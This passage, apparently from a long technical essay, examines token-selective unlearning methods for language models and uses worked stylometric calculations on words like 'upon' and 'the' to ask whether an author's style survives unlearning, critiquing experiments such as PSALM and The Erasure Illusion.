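$$\Delta_i=\left|\log p_i^{\text{original}}-\log p_i^{\text{masked}}\right|.$$

The birthplace in an answer should depend heavily on the person's name, while the words "was born in" should depend on it only a little. Wu and Zhou add entropy to catch facts that the model knows only weakly. They rescale both measures to the range 0 to 1 within each answer and score each token as $\phi_i=0.7\,\bar\Delta_i+0.3\,\bar H_i$, where $\bar\Delta_i$ is the rescaled dependence on the name and $\bar H_i$ is the rescaled entropy.

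The hard version of TokenUnlearn gives a weight of 1 to the fifth of tokens with the highest scores and zero to the rest, so most function words are not penalised. The soft version makes the weights proportional to $e^{\phi_i/0.5}$. Since $\phi_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the smallest weight in an answer is at least $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the largest. Soft weighting therefore still penalises every "the" and "of", though less than it penalises the facts.

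### Reinforcing the general words

Targeted Information Forgetting, a framework from Zhou and colleagues, spares more than function words. It first divides the text to be forgotten into unwanted words and general words. Either ChatGPT does this from instructions, or DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, predicts each word from its surroundings. Words that DistilBERT predicts correctly count as general, and the rest count as unwanted. Zhou and colleagues say that just classing "the", "is" and "an" as general would already help a model keep its abilities.

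The framework then trains the model to keep predicting the general words, which have a weight of $-1$ in the weighted loss. When ChatGPT does the sorting, most function words fall into this group, so the model is trained further to use them as the source did. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) likewise applies a retain loss to every answer word outside its mask. This is a safeguard when removing facts, but it could work against the purpose when removing a style.

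The division is less predictable with DistilBERT. If Stagg writes "upon" where DistilBERT predicts "on", the method treats the word as unwanted and penalizes it. This matters for real prose because Zhou and colleagues used only DistilBERT on the MUSE benchmark, whose Harry Potter texts were too long for ChatGPT.

They also replaced NPO for the unwanted words. A model can lower a word's probability by raising the logits of all the other words, which may disturb predictions that should stay the same. Their replacement acts on the unwanted words' own logits:

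$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i\right)\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of the $i$-th of $m$ unwanted tokens, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The loss falls as these logits drop below their original values. The full method, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), combines it with the training on general words.

### Learned weights

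*Learning What to Forget* defines the right weights by what forgetting a token would cost. Write $R(\theta)$ for the loss on the retain set and $R^\star$ for its lowest possible value. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest value that the forget loss can take. The cost is

$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\left[R(\theta)-R^\star+\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_{\min}\right].$$

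An invented author's birthplace is a suitable target if the model can forget it without getting worse at the retain texts. Forgetting "the" would make the model much worse at the retain texts because they use the word too.

Computing $\kappa_i$ exactly would require a separate round of training for every token. The paper's method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), instead learns to estimate the weights from the model's internal state at each token. It alternates between updating the model and updating the formula for the weights. Every weight starts at one half, and two additional terms push the weights towards 0 or 1 and hold their average near a chosen level. Function words should end with weights near zero, though the method is given no information about which words are function words.

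### One sentence under three methods

Suppose one of Stagg's novels contains the sentence "Inspector Pell stood upon the quay." The table gives invented probabilities and entropies for the five words after "Inspector". The weights in each of the last three columns are scaled to add up to 5 so that the methods can be compared.

| Word | Probability | Entropy | Noun mask | SatImp | ETW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
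| Pell | 0.90 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| stood | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| upon | 0.10 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.59 | 0.40 |
| quay | 0.30 | 2.3 | 2.50 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

For ETW, the entropies add up to 10, so "upon" gets a weight of $5\times2.4/10=1.2$. For SatImp, the unscaled weight of "the" is $0.8^5\times0.2=0.0655$. The five unscaled weights add up to 0.1263, so "the" gets a scaled weight of $5\times0.0655/0.1263=2.59$.

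The noun mask gives no weight to either function word, "the" or "upon". SatImp gives "the" the largest weight in the sentence and "upon" almost none, because the model assigned "upon" a low probability. ETW gives "upon" an above-average weight, because several other prepositions would have fitted. Multiplying the weights by $1-p_i$ gives a push on "upon" of 1.08 under ETW and almost zero under SatImp, while the push on "the" is 0.08 under ETW and 0.52 under SatImp.

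Selective Unlearning could penalise the whole sentence. If the assistant trained on Stagg gives "Pell" and "quay" much higher probabilities than the other assistant does, both words pass the threshold, and their five-token windows also cover "stood", "upon" and "the". This example doesn't show how far such a penalty would change an author's habits across a whole book.

### Results on news articles

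There is modest evidence that selecting which words to forget preserves a model's abilities. The table below shows results on MUSE-News, the part of MUSE built from BBC articles. The rows for the retrained reference and TPO come from Zhou and colleagues, and the rest come from *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*. "With retain training" means that the model was also trained on the retain set.

| Model | Copying of forget articles | Knowledge of forget articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
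|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Retrained reference | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Selective Unlearning (n-gram) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| TPO with retain training | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Selective Unlearning kept 0.20 of the knowledge it was meant to retain, compared with 0.17 for gradient ascent with retain training. That gain is smaller than the differences between laboratories' results for the same method. Gradient ascent with retain training kept 0.17 in the table but 0.06 in Zhou and colleagues' own runs, and NPO with retain training kept 0.30 in the table but 0.42 in their runs.

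Selective Unlearning also removed too much knowledge of the forgotten articles, and TPO removed too little. A model that never trained on the articles still scores 0.32 on knowledge of them, while Selective Unlearning left almost none and TPO left 0.55, which is closer to the original model. NPO without any word selection came closer to matching a retrained model than Selective Unlearning did on all three measures.

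### Results on TOFU

ETW did well on small models. In the comparison with the retrained model, a p-value above 0.05 counts as a success. When a one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to forget 20 TOFU authors, the p-value was about 0.32 for ETW, 0.09 for NPO and less than 0.01 for SatImp and the noun mask. ETW also lowered the average probability of the answer words from 0.957 to 0.415, the same as in the retrained model. On an older seven-billion-parameter Llama model, however, ETW's p-value was only 0.01, and NPO's was 0.47.

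SatImp removed much more than the retraining claim requires. Yang and colleagues scored how easily someone could extract exact answers from the model. When they made Llama 2 forget 20 authors, the score fell from 0.861 to 0.015 on the forget set and from 0.853 to 0.667 on the retained authors. A comparison with a retrained model gave a p-value of about $10^{-18}$, so the two models clearly differed. Yang and colleagues think the p-value is a poor measure, since a model can score badly on it and still have forgotten thoroughly. That is reasonable if the aim is to suppress answers, but a developer making the retraining claim couldn't dismiss the p-value so easily.

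Wu and Zhou tried token selection with gradient ascent, WGA, NPO and RMU, and it improved all four. On Llama 2, restricting gradient ascent to the top fifth of tokens raised the extraction score on retained answers from 0.418 to 0.630 and lowered it on forgotten answers from 0.163 to 0.072. NPO gained about as much, rising from 0.471 to 0.658 on retained answers and falling from 0.214 to 0.082 on forgotten ones. WGA gained less on this model, rising from 0.642 to 0.679 on retained answers and falling from 0.126 to 0.095 on forgotten ones, but on Qwen3-8B its score on retained answers rose from 0.576 to 0.686. Penalising more than a fifth of the tokens made the results worse.

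*Learning What to Forget* separates the choice of words from the choice of loss. A language model judged answers to paraphrased questions, and the net score is the percentage drop in performance on the forgotten authors minus the percentage drop on the retained ones. The saturated loss is $p_i^{\beta}\log p_i$, which builds WGA's weight into the loss. Its minimum is at $p_i=e^{-1/\beta}$, so the loss gives no incentive to lower a word's probability further.

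| How the method chose words | Loss | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two language models | Plain gradient ascent | 27.2 |
| Noun mask | UNDIAL's own loss | 35.4 |
| Entropy (ETW) | Plain gradient ascent | 39.4 |
| Correct answer labels | Plain gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| Gap between two n-gram models | Plain gradient ascent | 39.7 |
| No selection (WGA) | Saturated | 41.5 |
| SatImp | Saturated | 60.7 |
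| Learned weights (ATWU) | Modified saturated | 78.1 |
| Correct answer labels | Saturated | 86.2 |

With plain gradient ascent, even correct labels scored slightly lower than WGA, which isn't designed to find the informative words. With the saturated loss, the same labels scored highest. These are single runs on a small model, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the 46.7-point gap between the two losses is too large to ignore. A developer who reports only which words a method targeted omits the loss, which is at least as important.

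Selecting which words to forget has also slightly improved the removal of hazardous knowledge. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biological and computer security, so its scores don't show how a model writes. On Llama 2, Wu and Zhou's hard selection lowered NPO's accuracy on the biology questions from 34.7% to 32.8% and raised its accuracy on a general exam from 54.8% to 56.9%. When Koh and colleagues adjusted each method until general accuracy was about 35%, ETW and the named-entity mask tied on biology at 36.45%.

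### What counts as the right word

Some studies also test directly whether a method identifies the informative words. They use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen informative word gets a larger weight than a randomly chosen structural one. Guessing gives 0.5. Koh and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' labels for TOFU and found that ETW's AUC was at least 0.06 higher than that of every rival weighting. The best method based on the probability of the actual word scored 0.66, while WGA did no better than guessing.

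*Learning What to Forget* ran a similar test with Zhou and colleagues' labels and did not find the same lead for ETW. Entropy, SatImp's importance measure and the noun mask all scored between 0.67 and 0.68, while ATWU scored 0.75. Selective Unlearning's comparison of two language models and the comparison of n-gram models scored between 0.54 and 0.63. ETW's advantage may depend on the labels or the model.

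The labels also limit what a high score can mean, because they class style as noise. In Koh and colleagues' test, only the core of the answer counts as informative, and every other word is structural. In the sentence about Aysha Al-Hashim, the informative part is "Love Inspired". The question asked what she "mostly" wrote, and the answer has "predominantly", a preference that might distinguish one writer from another. The labels put that word in the same class as "the" and "of". A method that gave it a large weight would get a lower AUC, and the best possible score would go to a method that ignored style completely.

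Wu and Zhou make the same choice in their theoretical argument. They prove that restricting the penalty to the critical tokens can improve the signal-to-noise ratio of the training updates by a factor on the order of the text's length divided by the number of critical tokens, which is about five for a text of 50 tokens with 10 critical ones. But they assume that the updates from all the other tokens contribute, on average, nothing to forgetting. That is plausible when the target is a birthplace, but when it is Stagg's way of writing, some of the useful signal is in those other tokens.

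## Why small habits can survive, with worked numbers

Content-focused unlearning sets the strength of its update separately at each word, while a stylometric test adds up evidence over a whole text. A difference too small to matter at any one word can therefore become obvious over a few thousand words. Whether a habit survives unlearning in this way depends largely on how it is spread through the author's sentences.

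### Adding up "upon"

Suppose that a word makes up a fraction $p$ of one author's words and a fraction $q$ of another's. In a text by the first author, each word adds on average

$$D=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

to the log-likelihood ratio in that author's favour. The first term covers the places where the word appears, and the second covers all the others. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

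A later recount of the Federalist papers, *An Accessible Python based Author Identification Process*, puts "upon" at 3.012 per thousand words for Hamilton and 0.161 for Madison, close to Mosteller and Wallace's rounded rates of 3 and 1/6. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.003, which looks negligible. But each "upon" is 18 times as likely under Hamilton's rate, so it adds $\log 18=2.89$ nats in his favour, while every other word subtracts only 0.00284. A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton should contain about six uses, for a total of

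$$6\times2.89-1{,}994\times0.00284\approx11.7\text{ nats},$$

or 0.0058 nats a word. That corresponds to odds of roughly 120,000 to 1 from a single preposition.

A 2,000-word essay by Madison gives weaker evidence, about 4.7 nats in his favour, or odds of 110 to 1, because even Hamilton would occasionally write that much without an "upon". An author who overuses a word is therefore easier to detect than one who avoids it.

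### Adding up "the"

Now suppose a source uses "the" 66 times per thousand words and other writers use it 60 times. These rates are invented, but Mosteller and Wallace's grouped counts for "to" imply a similar difference, with about 41 per thousand for Hamilton and 35 for Madison. For "the", $D$ is 0.00031 nats a word. That gives 0.6 nats in 2,000 words, which is almost no evidence, and 31 nats in 100,000 words, which would be overwhelming evidence if the calculation's assumptions held.

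When the two rates are close, $D$ is approximately $(p-q)^2/2q(1-q)$, so halving the difference cuts the evidence to a quarter. If unlearning lowered the source's rate from 66 to 63, a developer could truthfully report having removed half of the habit, but an auditor could still get the same evidence of it from about four times as much text.

An auditor can also combine words. If fifty words were independent and each provided as little evidence as "the", together they would provide about 31 nats in a 2,000-word text. Words are not quite independent, so Mosteller and Wallace suggested cutting their log odds by about 9%. Some texts also provide less evidence than others. In Federalist No. 55, the common words gave no useful evidence either way, and distinctive words such as "whilst" were scarcer than usual.

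The same addition works for patterns more complex than the rate of a word. In *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026) compare a document's probability under a model of one author's grammar with its probability under models of other people's. They report that this ratio performed best overall when tested against seven other methods on twelve datasets. The way an author arranges function words can therefore add to the evidence from how often the author uses them.

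### Why more words may not be enough

These totals assume an author's rate stays the same from one text to the next. Mosteller and Wallace found that for many words it does not. When they allowed for this variation, the log odds for one of Hamilton's essays fell by more than half, which divided the odds by about 22,000.

Their counts for "to" show how much one writer's use of a word can vary. Across Hamilton's 48 papers, the standard deviation was about 6 uses per thousand words. Chance alone would give about 4.4 for papers of 2,000 words, so his underlying rate must also have varied, with a standard deviation of about 4. Hamilton's and Madison's average rates differed by only about 6.

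Adding more words to the same essay cannot average out that variation. The difference between the authors would be about 1.4 standard deviations with one 100,000-word text, but nearly 7 with fifty separate texts of 2,000 words. The figure of 31 nats for "the" is therefore too high for one long novel but more realistic for many short pieces. This helps anyone testing a language model, because the model can write as many separate pieces as the tester wants.

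### Sharp and diffuse habits

Selective unlearning could still catch "upon", even though its average probability gap of 0.003 is far below any plausible threshold. That average covers every word in the text, and most positions could never hold "upon". Unlearning methods work with the probabilities at particular positions, where the gap can be much larger.

Suppose that one place in every hundred words allows only "on" or "upon", and that the source chooses "upon" in 32% of these places while other writers choose it in 2%. These invented figures give overall rates of 3.2 and 0.2 per thousand words, close to the real ones. Hamilton and Madison may have differed even more. In the *Accessible Python* recount, Hamilton used "upon" and "on" about 3.0 times each per thousand words, while Madison used "on" 6.8 times. If every "on" could have been an "upon", Hamilton chose "upon" half of the time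 and Madison 2% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because some phrases allow only one of the two words.

For comparison, suppose that "the" is a serious option in 200 of every 1,000 positions, and that the source chooses it 33% of the time and other writers 30%. These percentages give the earlier rates of 66 and 60 per thousand. All the figures in the table follow from these invented numbers and assume, for simplicity, that each position has only two options.

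| | "Upon" or "on" | "The" or another word |
|---|---|---|
| Places per 1,000 words | 10 | 200 |
| How often the source chooses the first option | 32% | 33% |
| How often other writers choose it | 2% | 30% |
| Gap in probability | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Entropy in nats, at the source's rate | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Evidence in 2,000 words, in nats | 12.8 | 0.8 |

A preference for "upon" is a sharp habit, meaning it makes a large difference in a few places, while a slightly high rate of "the" is diffuse and makes a small difference in many places.

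Selective Unlearning, which compares two assistant models' predictions, could catch the sharp habit. With an illustrative threshold of 0.1, it would catch the habit with a gap of 0.30 but miss "the", whose gap is 0.03. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would catch "the" as well, but it would also select many ordinary words, which the method is designed to avoid.

Even the sharp habit could be missed if the assistants are n-gram models, because they use only a few preceding words, which are not enough to identify the author. If the source wrote 10% of the assistant's training text, the assistant would blend everyone's habits and give "upon" a probability of about $0.1\times0.32+0.9\times0.02=0.05$. An assistant trained without the source would give it 0.02, so the gap would shrink from 0.30 to 0.03. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* also describes a version that compares an assistant trained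 only on the forget set with one trained only on the retain set. This would restore the full gap. A large language model could keep most of the gap in either version if it identified the source's prose from the surrounding text.

Koh and colleagues' entropy weighting would penalise the words in both kinds of place, because entropy does not distinguish choices where the source is unusual from choices where everybody hesitates. A noun mask would not act directly on either habit.

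### Why penalising a choice may not change it

Selecting the right places may not weaken the habit. The source's text contains both "on" and "upon", and a method that penalises whichever word appears will penalise both.

Take 100 of the places where the two words compete, and suppose that the model has learned the source's 32% preference but has not memorised which word comes where. In 32 places the text has "upon", and the penalty pushes that word's logit down with a strength of $1-0.32=0.68$. In the other 68 places the text has "on". Making "on" less likely makes "upon" more likely, and pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.32. The totals are

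$$32\times0.68=21.8\text{ down},\qquad 68\times0.32=21.8\text{ up}.$$

They cancel exactly, whatever the source's preference, as long as the model has learned that preference accurately. The model's loss on this choice is then already at its minimum, so a small step in either direction makes almost no difference to it.

The balance is unstable. If something else in the training moves "upon" down to 30%, the penalty pushes it lower, and if it moves up to 34%, the penalty pushes it higher. Gradient ascent could in principle leave the model never or always writing "upon", with no special tendency to stop at other writers' 2%.

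Entropy weighting has the same problem, because in each of these places the weight is the same whichever word appears. Selective Unlearning as published has it too, because it uses the absolute size of the gap, and the two assistants' probabilities for "on" (0.68 and 0.98) differ by as much as their probabilities for "upon". Weighted gradient ascent may even strengthen the habit at first. If each word's weight is its probability, "on" gets more than twice the weight of "upon", and the upward push on "upon" is about twice the downward push.

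A method can avoid the problem by penalising only the words that the source makes more likely. Eldan and Russinovich came close to this when they chose substitute words for the Harry Potter books, because they lowered only the logits that extra training on the books had raised. In the example above, their procedure would probably make "on" the training target throughout.

This calculation treats the habit as a single number, but a real model's preference varies with the sentence. It is also not evidence against using these methods to remove memorised passages. If the model has memorised where each "upon" falls, the penalty weakens that memory, but the model may then revert to the source's general preference.

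### Side effects of shared parameters

The first objection is that training a model to forget Inspector Pell could accidentally disturb Stagg's prepositions, because all words share the same parameters. Plain gradient ascent cut usefulness to zero on MUSE's Harry Potter texts, and a model damaged that badly is unlikely to have kept its small stylistic habits. Koh and colleagues also warn that selecting words during training cannot fully prevent side effects, because a small change to an early word can alter everything the model writes after it.

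Diffuse habits, which selection is most likely to miss, are also easier to change by accident than sharp ones. Lowering "the" from 33% to 30% in the example above takes a shift of only 0.14 in the difference between the two options' logits, while lowering "upon" from 32% to 2% takes a shift of 3.1.

However, an accidental shift of 0.14 could just as easily raise "the" from 33% to 36%. Random shifts like this across fifty common words would blur the source's pattern without removing it. They would also add new deviations, so the model might become harder to attribute to the source but no closer to the retrained reference.

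Some side effects have a predictable direction. When a model stops predicting a name, the lost probability has to go to other words, and "the" is often a natural substitute. If unlearning replaced "Pell" with "the inspector" five times per thousand words, the rate of "the" would rise by 5 per thousand, nearly as much as the invented difference between the source and other writers. This would make the habit more pronounced if the source already used "the" often, but could hide it if the source used "the" rarely.

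### The pull of the retain set

The second objection is that most developers also train on the retain set, which consists of other people's writing. If the model gives "upon" too high a probability in those texts, ordinary training lowers it. This could break the tie between the two penalties in favor of removing the habit.

How far the rate falls depends on whether the model treats the source's sentences differently from everyone else's. Suppose first that it does not, so that it has a single probability $x$ for "upon" wherever the choice arises. Let the penalty on the forget set have $\lambda$ times the force of the training on the retain set, with $\lambda$ less than 1. The retain texts push the logit by $0.02-x$, and the forget texts push it by $-\lambda(0.32-x)$. These balance when

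$$x=\frac{0.02-0.32\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

Without any penalty, the model settles at other writers' rate of 2%. At $\lambda=0.05$ it settles at 0.4%, and above about 0.06 the formula gives a negative number, so "upon" keeps getting rarer. On these assumptions the habit disappears, but the penalty leaves the developer with a model that uses "upon" less than a retrained reference would.

Now suppose the model does recognise the source's prose. It already uses "upon" 2% of the time in other writers' sentences, so training on their texts doesn't change that rate. In the source's sentences it still predicts "upon" 32% of the time, and the penalties on the two options cancel. The model therefore keeps the full habit in any context that calls for the source's style, including when a user asks for a story in that style.

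A real model presumably falls between these extremes. Language models readily pick up an author's style from a page of text, which favours the second case. But they also share parameters across authors, so training on one writer's prepositions probably has some effect on another's. The composition of the retain set should matter too, because books by the source's contemporaries would put the model in similar contexts and affect the habit more than encyclopedia articles would.

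### Measuring what happens to common words

Experiment can settle the size of these effects more reliably than further calculation. For each common word, a researcher would need the model's rate before unlearning ($r_{\text{before}}$), its rate afterwards ($r_{\text{after}}$) and the average rate of several retrained references ($r_{\text{ref}}$), all from new writing in response to the same prompts. The share of the excess that unlearning has removed is

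$$f=\frac{r_{\text{before}}-r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}-r_{\text{ref}}}.$$

An $f$ of 0 means the habit is unchanged, and 1 means it matches the references. A negative value means unlearning has strengthened the habit, and a value above 1 means the model has overshot the references. If "upon" fell from 3.2 to 2.6 per thousand and its rate in the references was 0.2 per thousand, $f$ would be 0.2.

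The researcher should test prompts with and without a request for the source's style, since a model that can identify the source may behave differently in the two cases. To measure how much of the change is accidental, the researcher could train another copy of the model to unlearn a different author's books of the same length. Changes that appear in both copies are probably side effects of unlearning in general. Repeating the experiment without the retain set, and then with a retain set of the source's contemporaries, would show how much training on the retain set contributes to the changes.

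Koh and colleagues compared their model's word probabilities with a retrained model's only for informative words, not for those they class as structural. They found that the overall pattern of entropy weights, which covers both classes, came to resemble the retrained model's. But entropy is a poor measure of such habits, because a model that chooses "upon" 32% of the time has the same entropy as one that chooses it 68% of the time.

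An average over all structural words could also be misleading, since a rise in "upon" might cancel a fall in "the". The comparison has to be word by word, and $f$ means little for any word whose original excess is no larger than the differences among the retrained references.

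## What experiments on forgetting books and styles have found

Scharrenberg and Sun came closest to directly testing the removal of a literary style. They built a scoring system called PSALM to detect resemblances that go beyond copied sentences. They trained a small language model on old Dutch books, made it unlearn some of them with NPO, and scored its writing at each stage. The style scores fell a long way but stayed above their starting level. Whether the remaining resemblance reflects the book authors' own style depends on details of the experiment.

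### How PSALM scores a resemblance

The books are out of copyright, date from before 1900 and come from eleven authors, with about three works each. Scharrenberg and Sun took excerpts of 200 to 800 tokens and had a language model write a request for each one. The request asked for a scene "in the style of" the work or its author, and mentioned characters, settings or events from the excerpt. This produced about 500 pairs, of which about 350 became the retain set and about 130 the forget set. The forget set included every book by some authors but only certain titles by others, whose remaining books stayed in the retain set.

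Scharrenberg and Sun used Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. It performed poorly on historical Dutch in pilot runs, so they trained one copy on English translations and another on modern Dutch versions. They then ran NPO on the forget set, with the usual added term for the retain set.

PSALM scores each output with a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, which is also given the excerpt that belongs to the request. Ten evaluators each cover one kind of resemblance. Two concern style (writing style and narrative voice), and four concern content (characters, plot, scenes and world-building). The other four cover parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements of the genre, which can make a resemblance lawful. For each evaluator, the judge answers several narrow questions and then gives an overall verdict, which becomes a score of 0 (clearly different), 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1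 (identical or nearly so).

The narrower questions about writing style cover vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical patterns, paragraph organisation and tone. None involves counting function words. The judge might still detect a marked difference in function words, because it assesses connectives, formality and sentence structure, which all depend partly on them. But a slightly high rate of "upon" would probably not change which of the five levels the judge assigns.

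Scharrenberg and Sun checked the judge on 50 pairs of short texts that they had designed with known degrees of similarity. The judge rated each pair five times, and 237 of the 250 ratings fell within 0.2 of the intended score. The other 13 all involved texts of medium or high similarity. The judge therefore applies the scale consistently, but the check doesn't show that readers, literary scholars or courts would agree with its ratings.

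### What changed after unlearning

The table shows average scores for the forget set. "Wording" combines exact copying with BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of shared word sequences. "Style" combines writing style and narrative voice. The scores after NPO are midpoints of the reported ranges, 0.11 to 0.13 for wording and about 0.25 to 0.35 for style.

| | Wording, English | Style, English | Wording, Dutch | Style, Dutch |
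|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the books | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| After training on the books | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| After NPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Share of the increase that NPO removed | 93% | 85% | 91% | 75% |

After training, the English model reproduced almost every excerpt word for word, and the Dutch model reproduced about nine in ten. After NPO, neither model reproduced any excerpt word for word.

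The percentages for style are rough. NPO removed between 79% and 91% of the increase in English, and between 70% and 81% in Dutch, depending on where in the reported range the true average lies. Scharrenberg and Sun also chose the spacing of the five scores, so removing 85% of the increase in the score isn't the same as removing 85% of a style. Although the average scores fell, a few outputs still counted as very similar or nearly identical to the forgotten excerpt, especially in their characters and world-building.

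NPO also lowered style scores on the books the model was supposed to keep (the retain set), from nearly 1 to about 0.83–0.86. The drop was statistically significant in English but not in Dutch.

### Copying and style fell together

A page copied from a novel is in the novelist's style, so a model that recites its training excerpts will score near 1 on style even if it can't write anything new in that style. The fall from 1 to 0.30 may therefore show mainly that the model stopped reciting the excerpts.

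Scharrenberg and Sun argue that memorising a style is distinct from memorising a text, partly because NPO reduced the overlap in wording more than the resemblance in style. That may be true, but their figures don't clearly separate the two. After NPO, the overlap in wording was still more than twice its original level, so some of the remaining resemblance in style could come from phrases the model retained.

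The retain set also shows little sign of style surviving without the original wording. After NPO, 55% of the English model's outputs on that set were still exact copies, and all its outputs on the set averaged 0.82 for writing style and 0.77 for BLEU. If the exact copies scored 1 on both measures, the other outputs must have averaged about 0.60 for style and 0.49 for BLEU. The same calculation for Dutch gives 0.69 and 0.71. So even the outputs that were no longer exact copies shared a good deal of wording with the originals.

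The choice of prompts makes the results harder to interpret. Scharrenberg and Sun tested the unlearned models with the same requests they had used in training. NPO had trained the model to avoid particular answers to those requests, so its effect should be strongest there. A model could score 0.30 on them and still write in an author's style when asked for a story on a new subject. The score could also be too high, because a request that names the characters and the setting will produce some resemblance even from a model that has never seen the book.

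That second possibility affects the comparison with the original models. According to one part of the paper, the original models received more abstract prompts than the trained ones, but an appendix describes a comparison on the same prompts. If the prompts did differ, the starting scores of 0.18 and 0.08 may be too low for a fair comparison.

PSALM also compares each output with only one excerpt. To test whether a score of 0.30 reflects a particular author's style, a researcher could score the same output against excerpts by the other ten authors. If those scores were also about 0.30, the original score would reflect old fiction in general, or the way these books were translated.

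### The missing reference model

The right standard for judging whether unlearning matched retraining is a copy of Llama trained in the same way on the 350 retain pairs alone, not the original Llama model. That copy would presumably learn general features of nineteenth-century storytelling from the retained books. Where only some of an author's titles were in the forget set, it would also learn from the author's other titles. It could easily score above 0.18 on the forgotten excerpts, and it might score above 0.30, in which case NPO would have removed too much. Scharrenberg and Sun did not train such a model, though it would have taken little computing. They estimate that the whole project needed about 30 hours on graphics processors.

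The paper formally tests whether unlearning returned the models to their original state. It treats two models as equivalent if their average scores differ by less than 0.1, and concludes that none of the unlearned models met this standard. But the printed table compares the unlearned models with the models trained on the books, rather than with the originals, on the retain set. An appendix gives the original English model a plot score of 0.98, the same as the score after training, although the original model averaged only 0.27 for all content on the retain set.

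The conclusion may still be right. After NPO, style scores on the forget set were about 0.12 above their original level in English and 0.22 above it in Dutch. However, the English gap is barely larger than the tolerance and could shrink with different prompts. A failed equivalence test also does not prove that two models differ, because a test on few or highly variable outputs can fail even when the models behave alike.

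### Whose function words were they?

Language models translated all the excerpts, so the models, not the Dutch authors, chose between "on" and "upon" in the English versions. Some of the authors' habits probably survived translation, such as long sentences or a narrator who comments on events, but the rates of English function words must come largely from the translating model. The model also affected function-word rates in the modern Dutch versions, but less, because it could keep more of the original words.

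The forget set and the retain set also had the same translator. NPO's retain term therefore favored keeping the translator's habits, and a reference model retrained without the forget set would have learned them too, so the experiment can't show whether unlearning removes an author's use of common words. TOFU has a similar problem because GPT-4 wrote all of it.

PSALM also does not test content-focused unlearning, because NPO penalises a whole excerpt, including its common words. The result fits the idea that unlearning leaves some style behind, but it doesn't show whether sparing common words leaves more. A better experiment would use novels in their original language, unlearn them once with plain NPO and once with a method that targets only nouns or names, and compare both models' use of common words with that of retrained reference models.

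### Text derived from a forgotten book

PSALM tested models on the passages they had unlearned. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how models handle text that is related to a forgotten book but not part of it.

They first trained Llama-3-8B on twelve fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them. They then used NPO to unlearn one novel, which was published too recently to be in Llama's original training data, and kept the other eleven as the retain set. To measure forgetting, they used Min-K%, a test of whether a text was in a model's training data. It uses the least probable words in a sentence, on the theory that even these will be fairly probable if the model has seen the sentence before.

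In the fan fiction, sentences tended to look less forgotten on the test when the model's internal representations of them were far from those of the novel's sentences. Jia and colleagues consider this a failure of the test, because someone who wants to remove a novel would also expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it.

How much this result matters depends on which claim the developer is making. The fan fiction was in the training data and was not a target of unlearning, so Min-K% correctly identified it as familiar. A model retrained without the novel would still have learned from the fan fiction, so the result doesn't contradict the retraining claim. It does matter for Jia and colleagues' broader goal of removing everything that resembles the novel.

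Fan fiction isn't available for every text, so Jia and colleagues also developed a way to generate derived sentences. They train a copy of the model further on the forget set. They then repeatedly rewrite sentences, favouring words that this extra training made more probable, while pushing the sentence's internal representation away from those of the original text. They keep a sentence only if it passes three checks:

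- The extra training must make it clearly more probable, which suggests that it contains something the model can learn from the forget set.
- It must be reasonably probable under the original model, which filters out gibberish.
- It must be well outside the usual distance between sentences in the forget set.

They tried this with three models, two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU) and three forget sets: the novel, a collection of toxic comments, and texts on hazardous biology. On each of the 18 unlearned models, they compared 100 derived sentences with samples of the original text, using seven common measures of forgetting. The average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1% of the 126 comparisons. Differences of that size were most common for the novel, occurring in 38 of 42 comparisons, and in all 38 the derived sentences looked less forgotten than the novel.

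In nine of the 77 large differences, the derived text looked more forgotten than the original. Jia and colleagues designed the sentences as hard cases, so the overall figure of 61.1% doesn't estimate how often a measure would fail on ordinary related text. When they relaxed the distance requirement, the differences shrank and some nearly vanished.

The larger problem is again the lack of a model retrained without the novel for comparison. Language models tend to give high probabilities to text that a language model wrote, and several of the seven measures are based on probability. A derived sentence could look less forgotten than a line from the novel just because it is more predictable. If a model that had never seen the novel showed the same gap, the gap would not be evidence that the tested model had retained anything from the novel.

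Jia and colleagues mention authorial style as something people may want a model to unlearn, but their sentences test for related knowledge rather than style. Their experiment still gives a good reason not to judge forgetting only on the texts in the forget set. A developer could lower a model's scores on Stagg's eleven novels without much changing what it writes about other fishing ports.

### Relearning from sentences of the same form

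Another way to check for traces of the forgotten material is to train the unlearned model briefly on harmless text and see whether the material comes back. Researchers call this benign relearning. In earlier tests with the BLUR benchmark, it worked best when the new text was about the same subject as the forgotten text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject.

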